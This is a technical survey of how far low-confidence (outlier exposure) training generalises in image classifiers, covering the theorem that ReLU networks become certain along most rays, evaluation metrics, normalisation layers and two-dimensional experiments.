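# How far learned low confidence reaches beyond the training outliers

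## Low-confidence training and the ways it can extend beyond its outliers

An image classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Researchers call pictures from the same source as its labelled training data in-distribution. In use, the classifier may also receive pictures from elsewhere, such as a photograph of tree bark given to a digit reader, which are called out-of-distribution, or outliers. It should give every class a low probability on outliers, but ordinary training does not reliably make it do so. Low-confidence training tries to teach this directly. The developer collects some outliers, shows them to the network alongside the labelled data, and penalises the network whenever it favours one class on them.

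The collected outliers are a tiny sample of the inputs that belong to no class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) remarked in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* that one would ideally sample almost infinitely many types of outlier, which is often infeasible. The method is therefore useful only if the classifier also has low confidence on inputs outside the training set. The reach of the training is the set of those inputs on which it does.

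### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K real numbers, the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all K classes. Confidence is the largest of the pₖ.

If a classifier assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to the classes cat, dog and horse, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the confidence is the largest of these, 0.665. Adding 100 to all three logits does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Multiplying the original logits by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, raises the confidence to 0.99995. Equal logits give each class a probability of one third, which is the lowest possible confidence with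 three classes.

The probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, so a classifier of cats, dogs and horses that is given a teapot still has to divide all its probability among those three classes. The nearest it can come to "none of these" is an even split. With K classes, its confidence p, the highest of the probabilities, can therefore never fall below 1/K. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) pointed this out in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and suggested rescaling p to (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), so that an even split counts as zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explained in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that even splits on outliers are uncommon, because the exponential in the softmax grows so fast that small additions to the logits change the probabilities a great deal.

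### ReLU networks

Most of the classifiers in this literature are ReLU networks. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector, and applies max(0, t) to every coordinate. The output layer does the same without the max. A hidden unit is therefore either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its value through unchanged. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network is one affine function, f(x) = Vx + a. Input space thus splits into finitely many linear regions, with one affine function on each. Convolutional layers, residual layers, and average or max pooling all keep this property.

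A toy classifier takes a single number x and has two classes, with logits max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1). Between −1 and 1 both logits are zero and the confidence is 0.5. At x = 3 the logits are 2 and 0 and the confidence is 0.88; at x = 10 it is 0.9999. The regions to the left of −1 and to the right of 1 extend to infinity, and in each of them one logit grows steadily while the other stays at zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under a mild condition, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray.

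### The training objective

The common form of low-confidence training minimises a sum of two averages:

average over labelled data of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over training outliers of [penalty(x′)]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. Three versions of the penalty matter most:

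- Lee and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the network's output, with a weight that they write as β.
- Hendrycks and colleagues, whose method is Outlier Exposure, use the cross-entropy between the same two distributions, −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ. They set λ to 0.5 for images.
- Hein and colleagues use the logarithm of the confidence itself, with λ = 1, so that half of every training batch consists of outliers.

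The penalties of Lee and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues differ only by the constant log K, so they have the same gradients. Both penalties and the logarithm of the confidence reach their minimum when every class receives 1/K, but the log-confidence behaves differently away from that minimum. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the cross-entropy penalty is 1.41, against a minimum of 1.10, while the log-confidence is −0.41, against a minimum of −1.10. For 20, 10 and 0, the cross-entropy penalty rises to 10, but the log-confidence stays just below its upper limit of zero. Its gradient with respect to the logits is also close to zero there, so the correction is weakest on the outliers where the network is most certain.

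Neither average includes inputs outside the two training sets, so the network's behavior on other inputs depends on its architecture and on how it happens to fit the samples.

The outliers may be noise, real images, or noise that an optimiser has altered to be as misleading as possible. Hein and colleagues make half their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixels uniformly at random, then blur them and stretch their contrast back to the full range. They call training on this noise CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation). Their stronger variant, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), searches around each noise image for the version with the highest confidence and penalises that one. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer large collections of real images. Lee and colleagues also train a generator to produce samples near the edge of the data.

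*AP-OOD* (2026) describes a large, varied collection of data as a stand-in for outliers that nobody can list in advance, but some fields have no such collection. Recordings of defective machines, for instance, are scarce because defects are rare.

Another design gives the network an extra class and trains it to assign outliers to that class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) evaluates both designs on plant disease images. It treats the extra class as a rough upper bound on what is achievable when the developer knows and labels the outlier distribution at training time. Outlier Exposure has the more ambitious stated aim of learning cues that generalise to outlier distributions absent from training.

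The same image collections recur throughout these experiments, sometimes as labelled data and sometimes as outliers.

| Collection | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | greyscale handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
| Fashion-MNIST | greyscale clothing items in the MNIST format |
| EMNIST, K-MNIST | handwritten letters; handwritten Japanese hiragana |
| Omniglot, notMNIST | handwritten characters; typeface characters |
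| SVHN | 32×32 colour photographs of house numbers, ten digit classes |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle |
| CIFAR-100 | the same format with 100 classes, none shared with CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet, Tiny ImageNet | a very large set of object photographs; a 200-class subset at 64×64 |
| SUN, LSUN, Places365 | photographs of scenes; several papers use only the LSUN classrooms |
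| Textures | photographs of textured surfaces |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 32×32 images scraped from the web, a common source of training outliers |

In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) note that 80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available. They instead use 300,000 random images that Hendrycks and colleagues released.

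### Three questions about reach

"Does the low confidence generalise?" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

One question is whether low confidence extends to inputs very close to a training outlier. Suppose a digit classifier has learned to give about 0.10 to every class on blurred noise. An optimiser then changes each pixel of one such noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whatever direction raises the confidence most. The result still looks like noise to a person. Hein and colleagues designed ACET because they expected that plain sampling might need too many noise images to cover such neighbourhoods.

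Another question is whether low confidence holds on outlier families that the developer never sampled. In one test, Hendrycks and colleagues gave emojis to an SVHN classifier that had learned low confidence on natural photographs. Lee and colleagues call the sampled families "seen" and the others "unseen". The answer depends on the pairing of training and test families, so a good result on emojis does not guarantee one on textures or letters of the alphabet.

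The last question is whether low confidence holds on inputs scaled far outside the data. Rashid and colleagues fill an array of the right shape with random values between 0 and 1 and multiply it by 10,000. The result is not a valid image, because pixel values stop at 1. Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply directly to inputs confined to that range, but it does apply to a classifier whose inputs have no upper limit.

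Success on one of these tests does not imply success on another. The altered noise image lies within a small box around a training outlier, but it is the worst point the optimiser found there. The emoji lies inside the valid pixel range, but its structure may resemble nothing in the outlier set. The scaled array may have the same structure as training noise and differ only in the size of its values. A network could give low confidence on every unfamiliar photograph in a benchmark and still give full confidence to noise multiplied by 10,000.

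Low confidence does harm when it spreads to inputs the classifier should recognise, such as blurred or otherwise degraded pictures of a known class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that Outlier Exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on shifted inputs by over 10%.

### Measuring low confidence

Mean maximum confidence is the model's average confidence over a test set. On outliers, lower is better, and the minimum is 1/K, or 0.10 for ten classes. The average can hide a few bad cases. If 99 of 100 outliers receive 0.10 and one receives 1.00, the mean is still only 0.109. This matters for the neighbourhood test, where the only concern is the rare bad input.

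AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier tells outliers from in-distribution inputs. It equals the chance that a random outlier gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution input, usually because the classifier is less confident on the outlier. AUROC is 50% for an uninformative detector and 100% for a perfect one. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that it is the same whichever group counts as positive, since swapping the groups only reverses the sign of both scores.

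FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, lacks that symmetry. It sets the detector's threshold so that 95% of one group is classified correctly, then measures the error rate on the other group. Hendrycks and colleagues fix the share of outliers detected, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as outliers. Hein and colleagues and Rashid and colleagues fix the share of in-distribution inputs accepted, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers wrongly accepted. Lower is better under both conventions, which makes the difference easy to miss.

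The FPR95 can differ greatly depending on whether the detector must catch 95% of the outliers or accept 95% of the in-distribution images. Suppose that 90 of 100 in-distribution images have a confidence of 0.99 and the other 10 have 0.50, while all 100 outliers have 0.60. To catch 95% of the outliers, the detector must flag everything at or below 0.60, including 10 in-distribution images, so the FPR95 is 10%. To accept 95% of the in-distribution images, it must lower its threshold to 0.50, which also accepts every outlier, so the FPR95 is 100%. The AUROC is 90% in both cases.

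Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complained that papers cite one another while switching between the two FPR95 conventions without explanation. The convention that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs appears in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses it. Lee and colleagues also follow it but report the share of outliers rejected, so higher is better. For CIFAR-10 with Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 9.5%, and Rashid and colleagues report 11.7% from their own run. These figures measure different errors on different sets of outliers, so they can't be compared directly.

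AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a detector separates outliers from normal inputs, which it can do even when its confidence on the outliers is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that an ordinary MNIST classifier had an AUROC of 99% against uniform noise, although its mean confidence on the noise was 83%. It could still separate the two because its confidence on real digits was even higher. Hein and colleagues found that an ordinary MNIST network separated digits from grey CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.996, but its mean confidence on those images was 0.49, nearly five times the minimum.

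The reverse also happens. Their ordinary CIFAR-100 network has a mean confidence of only 0.57 on house numbers, yet its AUROC is a modest 0.71 because its confidence on its own test images averages 0.75. A confidence of 0.83 would therefore suggest an outlier if it came from the digit classifier, but it would be ordinary for the CIFAR-100 network. Someone who takes the top probability at face value needs the network to have low confidence on outliers. Good ranking can be enough for someone who has set a threshold for one particular network, as long as later outliers also fall below it.

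## The theorem: why ReLU classifiers become certain along most rays

Low-confidence training lowers a network's confidence at its training outliers. Far enough out in any fixed direction, though, a ReLU network becomes a single affine function, and in nearly every direction one class's score then pulls further ahead of the others, making the network more certain. Hein and colleagues proved this for ReLU classifiers in general, regardless of training method, so it limits the reach of low-confidence training wherever inputs can grow without bound.

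### The theorem and its condition

On one linear region, a ReLU network has the form f(x) = Vx + a. The matrix V has one row per class, and the row vₖ determines how quickly the logit of class k changes as the input moves. The vector a holds a constant offset for each class.

Hein and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that if no region's V has two identical rows, then for almost every input x there is a class k whose probability at αx tends to 1 as α grows.

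If two classes had identical rows in some region, their logits would differ only by a constant there. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening in a normally trained network, unless its output were constant anyway. They add that even then, the theorem would still hold for inputs outside that region.

The assumption concerns only the network's weights, so the theorem applies after ordinary training, after training with CEDA, ACET or Outlier Exposure, and even before any training.

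### The proof

The first step of the proof is to show that every ray ends up in one linear region and stays there. Linear regions are convex, so the line segment between any two points of a region lies inside it. If a ray left a region and later came back, the stretch in between would join two points of the region and so lie inside it, which contradicts the ray having left. A ray can therefore visit each region only once. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one, which is called its outer region.

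In the outer region, the logit of class k at αx equals α(vₖ·x) + aₖ. As a function of α this is a straight line with slope vₖ·x. Let k* be the class with the greatest slope. Its lead over another class l is

α(vₖ* − vₗ)·x + aₖ* − aₗ

The offsets are fixed while the first term grows with α, so class k* eventually overtakes every other class, and its lead over each one grows without limit.

Finally, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(zₖ*) gives

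pₖ* = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead over class l))

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 classes. As the leads go to infinity, every term in the sum goes to zero and pₖ* goes to 1.

The class that wins far along a ray need not be the class that the network assigns to x. Suppose three logits along a ray are 0.03α, 0.02α + 4 and −0.05α + 1. At α = 1 the second class has a probability of 0.94. At α = 400 the first two classes tie at 0.5 each, and at α = 1,000 the first class has 0.998. Someone who tested this network only at α = 400 would find it fairly uncertain and might wrongly expect it to become more uncertain further out.

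*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in regression networks, which output a number instead of class probabilities. Outside the training range, no data cause the network to bend again, so its prediction follows the last affine piece indefinitely. Adding layers produces more bends where the data are, but the outermost regions remain unbounded. In a classifier, several logits extend this way at different rates, and softmax turns their growing differences into certainty.

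### What "almost any" leaves out

The proof fails when classes tie for the greatest slope. Classes k and l have the same slope along the ray through x when (vₖ − vₗ)·x = 0. If the rows vₖ and vₗ differ, the solutions form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line if the input has two coordinates and a plane if it has three. A network has finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so these hyperplanes have zero total volume. The theorem needs its condition because the equation holds for every x when the two rows are identical.

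On a tied ray, the confidence converges to a value below 1 determined by the offsets of the tied classes. If two classes out of ten tie and have equal offsets, the probability of each tends to 0.5. A limit of 0.1 would require all ten classes to tie with equal offsets. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider ties in every outer region highly unlikely, because nothing in training enforces them.

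Confidence stays low near a boundary where two classes tie, however far out the boundary runs. In a two-class network, confidence is below 0.999 wherever the lead is smaller than 6.9. Within one outer region, those points form a strip of constant width, 13.8 divided by the length of v₁ − v₂. The strip never ends, but it covers a shrinking share of directions as the distance grows. On a map of the plane, it looks like a thin pale line between two large areas of high confidence.

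The theorem also covers rays that start at a point x₀ other than the origin and move in a direction v, giving inputs x₀ + αv. Moving the starting point only changes the offsets in the network's first layer, so the shifted network is still a ReLU network. Rashid and colleagues use such inputs in one of their tests, where they start from a noise image and move 10,000 units in a random direction.

### The scale at which certainty arrives

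The theorem does not give the distance at which a network becomes confident. It holds whether the network reaches 99.9% confidence at α = 2 or at α = 10¹⁵, although a user might encounter the first case every day and the second never.

A simple case gives a formula. Suppose that a ray has entered its outer region and that all K − 1 other classes trail the winner by the same amount, gα + c. Here g is the rate at which the lead grows and c is the difference in offsets. The confidence is then

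1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−(gα + c)))

Setting this to at least 1 − ε and solving for α gives

α ≥ (ln((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) − c) / g

With ten classes, ε = 0.001 and c = 0, the logarithm is 9.10. If g = 0.01, confidence reaches 99.9% at a scale of about 910. The rise looks like this:

| Scale α | Lead of the winning class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 220 | 2.2 | 0.50 |
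| 500 | 5 | 0.94 |
| 910 | 9.1 | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.99999998 |

The scale is inversely proportional to g, so a network with g = 0.1 reaches 99.9% confidence at a scale of 91, and one with g = 0.0001 at about 91,000. The scale depends much less on the required confidence. Going from 99% to 99.9%, or from 99.9% to 99.99%, adds about 230 to the scale when g = 0.01.

In real networks, the other classes trail by different amounts, but the smallest rate and the smallest offset difference still give a large enough scale. The formula applies only once the ray has entered its outer region, and the confidence may be high well before that. The rate g equals (vₖ* − vₗ)·x, so it depends on the input as well as the weights. An input twice as large has twice the g and needs half the scale.

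The formula also shows the limits of testing at one fixed scale. At the scale of 10,000 that Rashid and colleagues use, a network with ten classes and c = 0 exceeds 99.9% confidence only if g is above about 0.0009. A network with a smaller g could stay below that confidence in the test and still become certain further out.

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax, usually to make a classifier's probabilities less extreme. The lead becomes (gα + c)/T, so the scale at which certainty arrives becomes

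α ≥ (T·ln((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) − c) / g

With c = 0, a temperature of 1,000 moves the point of 99.9% confidence from 910 to about 910,000, but confidence still approaches 1 in the limit. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. Hein and colleagues also object to this change because it moves the input toward higher confidence, which is the wrong direction for a far-away input.

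### What training on outliers can change

Low-confidence training can make g smaller. The rows of V in an outer region are products of the same weight matrices that the network uses everywhere else, so a change in the weights that flattens the logits near the outliers may also flatten them further out. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also tends to make g smaller. On three of four datasets, Hein and colleagues found that ACET raised the scale at which their networks reached 99.9% confidence.

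Outliers directly constrain an outer region only if some of them lie in it. If some do, they could in principle constrain it completely. Suppose the input has d coordinates, d + 1 outliers lie in one region without all falling on a common hyperplane, and the network gives every class exactly the same probability on each of them. The difference between any two logits is affine in that region and zero at all d + 1 points, so it is zero across the whole region. All K rows of V are then identical, and the theorem no longer applies there.

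This is hard to achieve for two reasons. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so each outer region would need 3,073 suitable outliers. Training also stops short of exact equality. Suppose one class's lead over the other nine rises from −0.01 to +0.01 across a cluster of outliers one unit wide. Confidence in the cluster never exceeds 10.1%, and the cross-entropy penalty is within about 0.000005 of its minimum, so training has almost no loss left to reduce. But the lead grows by 0.02 per unit of distance, and if the region extends to infinity in that direction, the network reaches 99.9% confidence about 455 units past the cluster.

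Outliers from a bounded area do not directly constrain the network in regions that begin outside it, because the loss would be the same whether the network were flat or steep there.

### A ReLU network that the theorem does not cover

The condition about identical rows is probably a technicality for trained networks. It still matters for finding the cause of the problem, because some ReLU networks violate it and have the low confidence that the developer wants.

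One can build such a network from bumps. For each coordinate of the input, two units in the first hidden layer compute max(0, xⱼ) and max(0, −xⱼ), whose sum is |xⱼ|. One unit in the second hidden layer then computes

b(x) = max(0, 1 − Σⱼ |xⱼ|/r)

This function is 1 at the origin, falls linearly to 0 along each ray, and is 0 wherever Σⱼ |xⱼ| is at least r. Replacing xⱼ by xⱼ − mⱼ centres the bump at any point m. Each class's logit is then a sum of bumps centred where examples of that class occur.

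A two-class network on the plane can have one logit that is a bump of height 5 and radius 1 centred at (−2, 0), and another that is the same bump centred at (2, 0). Its confidence is 0.993 at either centre and 0.92 halfway to the edge of a bump. Outside both bumps the two logits are zero, so the confidence is exactly 0.5, even at (0, 3,000,000). With K classes it would be exactly 1/K. In the region that extends to infinity, V is all zeros, so its rows are identical and the theorem does not apply to this network.

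He, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements*, give the general result behind this example. A ReLU network can represent every continuous piecewise linear function of d variables, with at most log₂(d + 1) hidden layers, rounded up. They also prove that bumps of this kind need at least two hidden layers when d is 2 or more. With a single hidden layer, each unit bends the function along a hyperplane that extends to infinity, so the bends cannot all stop at the edge of a bounded area.

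A sum of bumps could simply memorise its training examples, so one may ask whether an accurate classifier can have the same property. It can. Take any ReLU image classifier f, and let s(x) be the total amount by which the pixel values in x fall outside the range from 0 to 1. ReLU units can compute s(x) as Σⱼ [max(0, xⱼ − 1) + max(0, −xⱼ)]. Let b(x) = max(0, 1 − s(x)), and choose a number M larger than the size of any logit that f produces on a valid image. Then replace each logit fₖ by

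min(max(fₖ(x), −M·b(x)), M·b(x))

On a valid image b(x) = 1, and the new logits equal the old ones. Once s(x) reaches 1, all the new logits are zero and the confidence is 1/K. Minima and maxima of piecewise linear functions are piecewise linear, so the result is also a ReLU network. It has the same accuracy as f and the same confidence on every valid image, including unfamiliar ones.

If all labelled images and training outliers have pixel values between 0 and 1, the two networks also have exactly the same training loss. The objective therefore does not favor the one with low confidence far from the training data, and the usual starting weights and training steps seem to lead to the other one.

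Hein and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent in the architecture, so only a change of architecture can solve it. This is too strong as a claim about what ReLU networks can represent. They are more accurate when they say that how to enforce identical rows during training is an open question. Vernekar and colleagues accept that a ReLU network could be confident only in closed areas around the data, but argue that low-confidence training is unlikely to find such a solution. In practice, a developer may still have to build in low confidence far from the data by hand. The replacement logits above do this, as do radial basis networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training points.

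### Inputs that stay inside a box

Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so scaling an image up soon takes it out of the valid range. An image whose brightest value is 0.5 leaves the range once α exceeds 2. Uniform noise in the CIFAR-10 format has 3,072 values, at least one of which is almost certainly very close to 1, so it leaves the range almost immediately. A network that reaches certainty at a scale of 910 does so on inputs that no correctly working camera pipeline would produce.

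Within the box of valid pixel values, the theorem neither predicts high confidence nor excludes it. A network can be 99.9% confident on an unfamiliar image because one logit leads the others by 9.1. Vernekar and colleagues point out that this is quite possible for networks that learned low confidence only near the data. Hein and colleagues found that stretching noise and then clipping its pixel values to the valid range often produced high confidence in ordinary networks. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a network is overconfident on valid images.

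The theorem matters more in practice where inputs have no natural upper limit. A table of hospital measurements may contain a value a thousand times too large because it is in the wrong unit, and a failing sensor may send an extreme reading. The same problem can occur with images if software passes pixel values from 0 to 255 to a network that expects values from 0 to 1. This mistake scales the input by α = 255, which is beyond the point of certainty for any network with ten classes, c = 0 and g above 0.036.

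### Normalisation and other activation functions

Many modern networks contain layers that rescale their own activations, and some of these layers make the theorem inapplicable. Rashid and colleagues prove that confidence can tend to 1 along a ray only if the winning logit's lead over every other logit grows without limit. An architecture that keeps the logits bounded therefore can't become arbitrarily certain.

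Layer normalisation limits the length of the vector that later layers receive, however large the input is. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. If all activations become a thousand times larger, so does the standard deviation, and the factor cancels.

Batch normalisation offers no such protection, as Rashid and colleagues note. At test time, it shifts and scales its inputs by fixed numbers computed from the training data. This is an affine step, so the network remains piecewise affine and the theorem still applies.

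A network with bounded logits can still be highly confident far from the training data. If the winning class can lead every other class by 10 within the bound, a ten-class network can be 99.96% confident on everything far away. Layer normalisation over 512 units produces vectors of length 22.6, the square root of 512. If the output-layer rows for two classes differ by a vector of length 1, one class can lead the other by as much as 22.6, which is practically indistinguishable from certainty.

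Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied the effect of training in the idealised case of infinitely wide networks that minimise squared error. They show that without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output, averaged over random starting weights, grow without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded everywhere, for any training set. The bound is proportional to the number of training examples, so it may be very loose, and it applies to a numerical output rather than a confidence.

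Their small experiments agree with the theory. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the networks' outputs continued in a straight line without normalisation and levelled off with it.

Ziomek and colleagues also prove that no single bound covers all the weights that minimise the training loss, even with layer normalisation. The guarantee depends on which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. The bump network shows the same dependence on training, but here it helps the developer.

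The proof of Hein and colleagues also relies on activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, has no exact linear regions. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks, with widths from 4 to 128, to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. Far from the data, the outputs of 14 networks grew without limit in both directions. In the remaining network, every input weight was positive, so all units switched off for very negative inputs and the output returned to a constant. That network had the worst fit of those with its width, but it shows that ordinary training can produce a flat outer region by accident. These are regression networks with one input, but two logits that grow at different rates would also lead a softmax to certainty.

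Rocha and colleagues mention a contrary finding by Kang and colleagues, who observed on eight datasets with shifted inputs that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to approach a constant prediction as inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best prediction that ignores the input, which for a classifier with balanced classes would be 1/K for each class. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to softmax outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs. The theorem is compatible with this observation because it describes the limit along a ray and allows any behaviour before that.

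### When an extra class is the winner

The theorem applies unchanged to a network with an extra class, which has K + 1 logits. Along almost every ray, the network becomes certain of one of the K + 1 classes, which is what the developer wanted if that class is the extra one.

Hein and colleagues write that a reject option would not help with far-away inputs. This is true of a rule that rejects inputs with low confidence, because confidence is high far from the data. An extra class for outliers could still help, because its logit could be the one that grows fastest away from the data. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that if the training outliers surround the data closely enough, the network may assign all outer regions to the extra class, but they cannot guarantee it.

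A one-dimensional example shows why it is easier to give outliers an extra class than to train for low confidence on them. Suppose a network is trained on class A at x = 0 and outliers at x = 5. With low-confidence training and two classes, the lead of A's logit over B's must fall from, say, 5 at x = 0 to zero at x = 5. If the network does not bend there, the lead keeps falling, and at x = 12 class B is ahead by 7 with a confidence of 0.999. To keep confidence low beyond x = 5, the network must bend at exactly the right place and then give both logits exactly the same slope. An extra class has to be behind A at x = 0 and ahead of it at x = 5. If the network does not bend again, the extra class's lead keeps growing. A small error in the weights changes how fast the lead grows but not which class wins.

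The network can still bend beyond the training outliers and become confident again, and outliers that cover only some directions don't determine its confidence in the others. Rashid and colleagues avoid both problems by redesigning the extra logit so that it eventually outgrows the other logits.

### Other measures of uncertainty

Some researchers have hoped that measures of uncertainty other than confidence would behave better far from the data. Ulmer and Cinà (2021) examined four measures in *Know Your Limits*: confidence, the variance of the predictions of several networks, the entropy of their average prediction, and the mutual information between the prediction and the network's parameters. Entropy is high when the average prediction is spread over many classes. Mutual information is high when each network makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ. The networks may be trained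 separately, as an ensemble, or obtained from a single network by randomly switching off different units on each run.

Ulmer and Cinà scale a single coordinate of the input, as when one of a patient's laboratory values becomes extreme. By the same convexity argument as before, the input ends up in one outer region of each network. They assume that the matrix V of that region has no zero entries for any network in the group, so every logit responds to every coordinate. They then prove that each of the four measures approaches a fixed value as the coordinate grows. If, in addition, no two classes respond equally to the coordinate, a single network becomes certain of one class, which is the counterpart of Hein and colleagues' theorem.

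The first assumption is slightly too weak to guarantee the stated result, that the gradient of the score with respect to the whole input tends to zero. With logits x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, for example, V has no zeros, but the difference between the logits remains 2x₂ as x₁ grows. The confidence is therefore constant along that line, but it still depends on x₂, so its gradient does not tend to zero. Requiring the classes to respond differently to x₁ repairs the statement.

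A toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons in the plane illustrates the theory. Large open areas of constant uncertainty extended away from the data. For one network, the matrix V had a zero entry at about 6.3% of the plotted points, all in a single outer region. Uncertainty also kept changing along the boundaries between the two classes, where the earlier theorem has a strip of low confidence.

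A fixed level of uncertainty can be high. If five networks are each certain far from the training data, and three choose class A while two choose class B, their average prediction stays at 0.6 and 0.4 however far the input moves. Its entropy is 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. The mutual information is also 0.67, because each network's own prediction has zero entropy. An entropy threshold would correctly flag this input. If all five choose A, all four measures show complete certainty. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect outliers. This is fair if "reliably" is taken strictly, since detection depends on whether the networks happen to disagree along the ray in question. In their experiment, an ensemble trained to encourage diversity had less pronounced areas of constant uncertainty than an ordinary one.

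In a two-class Bayesian ReLU network, which replaces each weight with a probability distribution, confidence converges to a constant below 1 as α grows. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) explains why. In an outer region, the average logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to α, and the confidence depends on their ratio. Under the paper's approximation, the limit is 0.83 if the two grow at the same rate and 0.99 if the average grows three times as fast.

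## Two-dimensional experiments with outliers near and far from the data

Low-confidence training might push the certainty that the theorem predicts so far out that no input reaches it in practice. When inputs have only two coordinates, researchers can check this by colouring the plane according to the network's output. Lee et al. and Vernekar et al. both did this with nearly the same network, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether training for low confidence close to the data also lowers confidence farther away.

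### Outliers from a large and a small square

Lee and colleagues used two classes, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and treated the square [−50, 50]² as the whole input space. Their network had two hidden layers of 500 units. They applied low-confidence training to it twice, each time with 100 outliers drawn at random from the part of a square outside both classes.

When the outliers came from all of [−50, 50]², the network remained overconfident close to the classes. When they came only from [−20, 20]², it was confident only on the classes and had low confidence everywhere else in the larger square, although 84% of that square lies outside the smaller one.

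Lee and colleagues write of "zero confidence", but their map has only three colours, for values below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, and above 0.8. With two classes, confidence can't fall below 0.5, so these values must be the probability of one class. "Low" confidence here therefore means the middle colour, which covers any confidence from 0.5 to 0.8.

The overconfidence near the classes probably arises because the outliers there are too sparse. When 100 outliers are spread over the large square's 10,000 square units, the average distance from any spot to the nearest outlier is about 5 units, compared with about 2 units when they are all in the smaller square. Only about 16 of the 100 would land in the smaller square. Lee and colleagues expected that more outliers from the large square would eventually produce the better map.

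Lee and colleagues explain the low confidence between the small square and the edge of the large one with the intuition that the effect of the data's boundary "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". By boundary they mean the edge of the data, where examples become rare, not the line that separates the two classes. If this propagation hypothesis were true, a developer could surround the data with a thin layer of outliers instead of trying to sample every kind, which is infeasible. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018) restate the idea more confidently in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, saying that the effect will carry over to all samples outside the training distribution.

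### Outliers along the edge of the data

Vernekar and colleagues tested the hypothesis with classes centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates. They count any point more than three standard deviations from both centres as an outlier. The network again has two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units.

In one experiment, the training outliers lay close to the edge of the data, and the test points were drawn evenly from the rest of [−50, 50]². After being trained to have low confidence on the outliers, the network was still highly confident on many test points far from the classes. Results were similar with different numbers of hidden units or input coordinates. They were also similar with sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, although fewer distant points received high confidence.

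When trained on the same outliers with an extra class, the network assigned the distant test points to that class. This fits the earlier argument that an extra class only needs to have the highest score, while low confidence requires all the class scores to be exactly equal. In experiments on images, Lee and colleagues had found that an extra class worked worse than low-confidence training, and they blamed overfitting to the training outliers. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that poorly generated outliers may have been at fault instead, but that explanation does not fit, because Lee and colleagues used a collection of real images as outliers in the comparison.

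In another experiment, Vernekar and colleagues drew both the training and the test outliers evenly from the whole of [−50, 50]². Both methods then separated the classes from the outliers well. This shows that the network can learn the task, but because the test outliers lie among the training outliers, it gives little evidence of how far low confidence extends beyond them.

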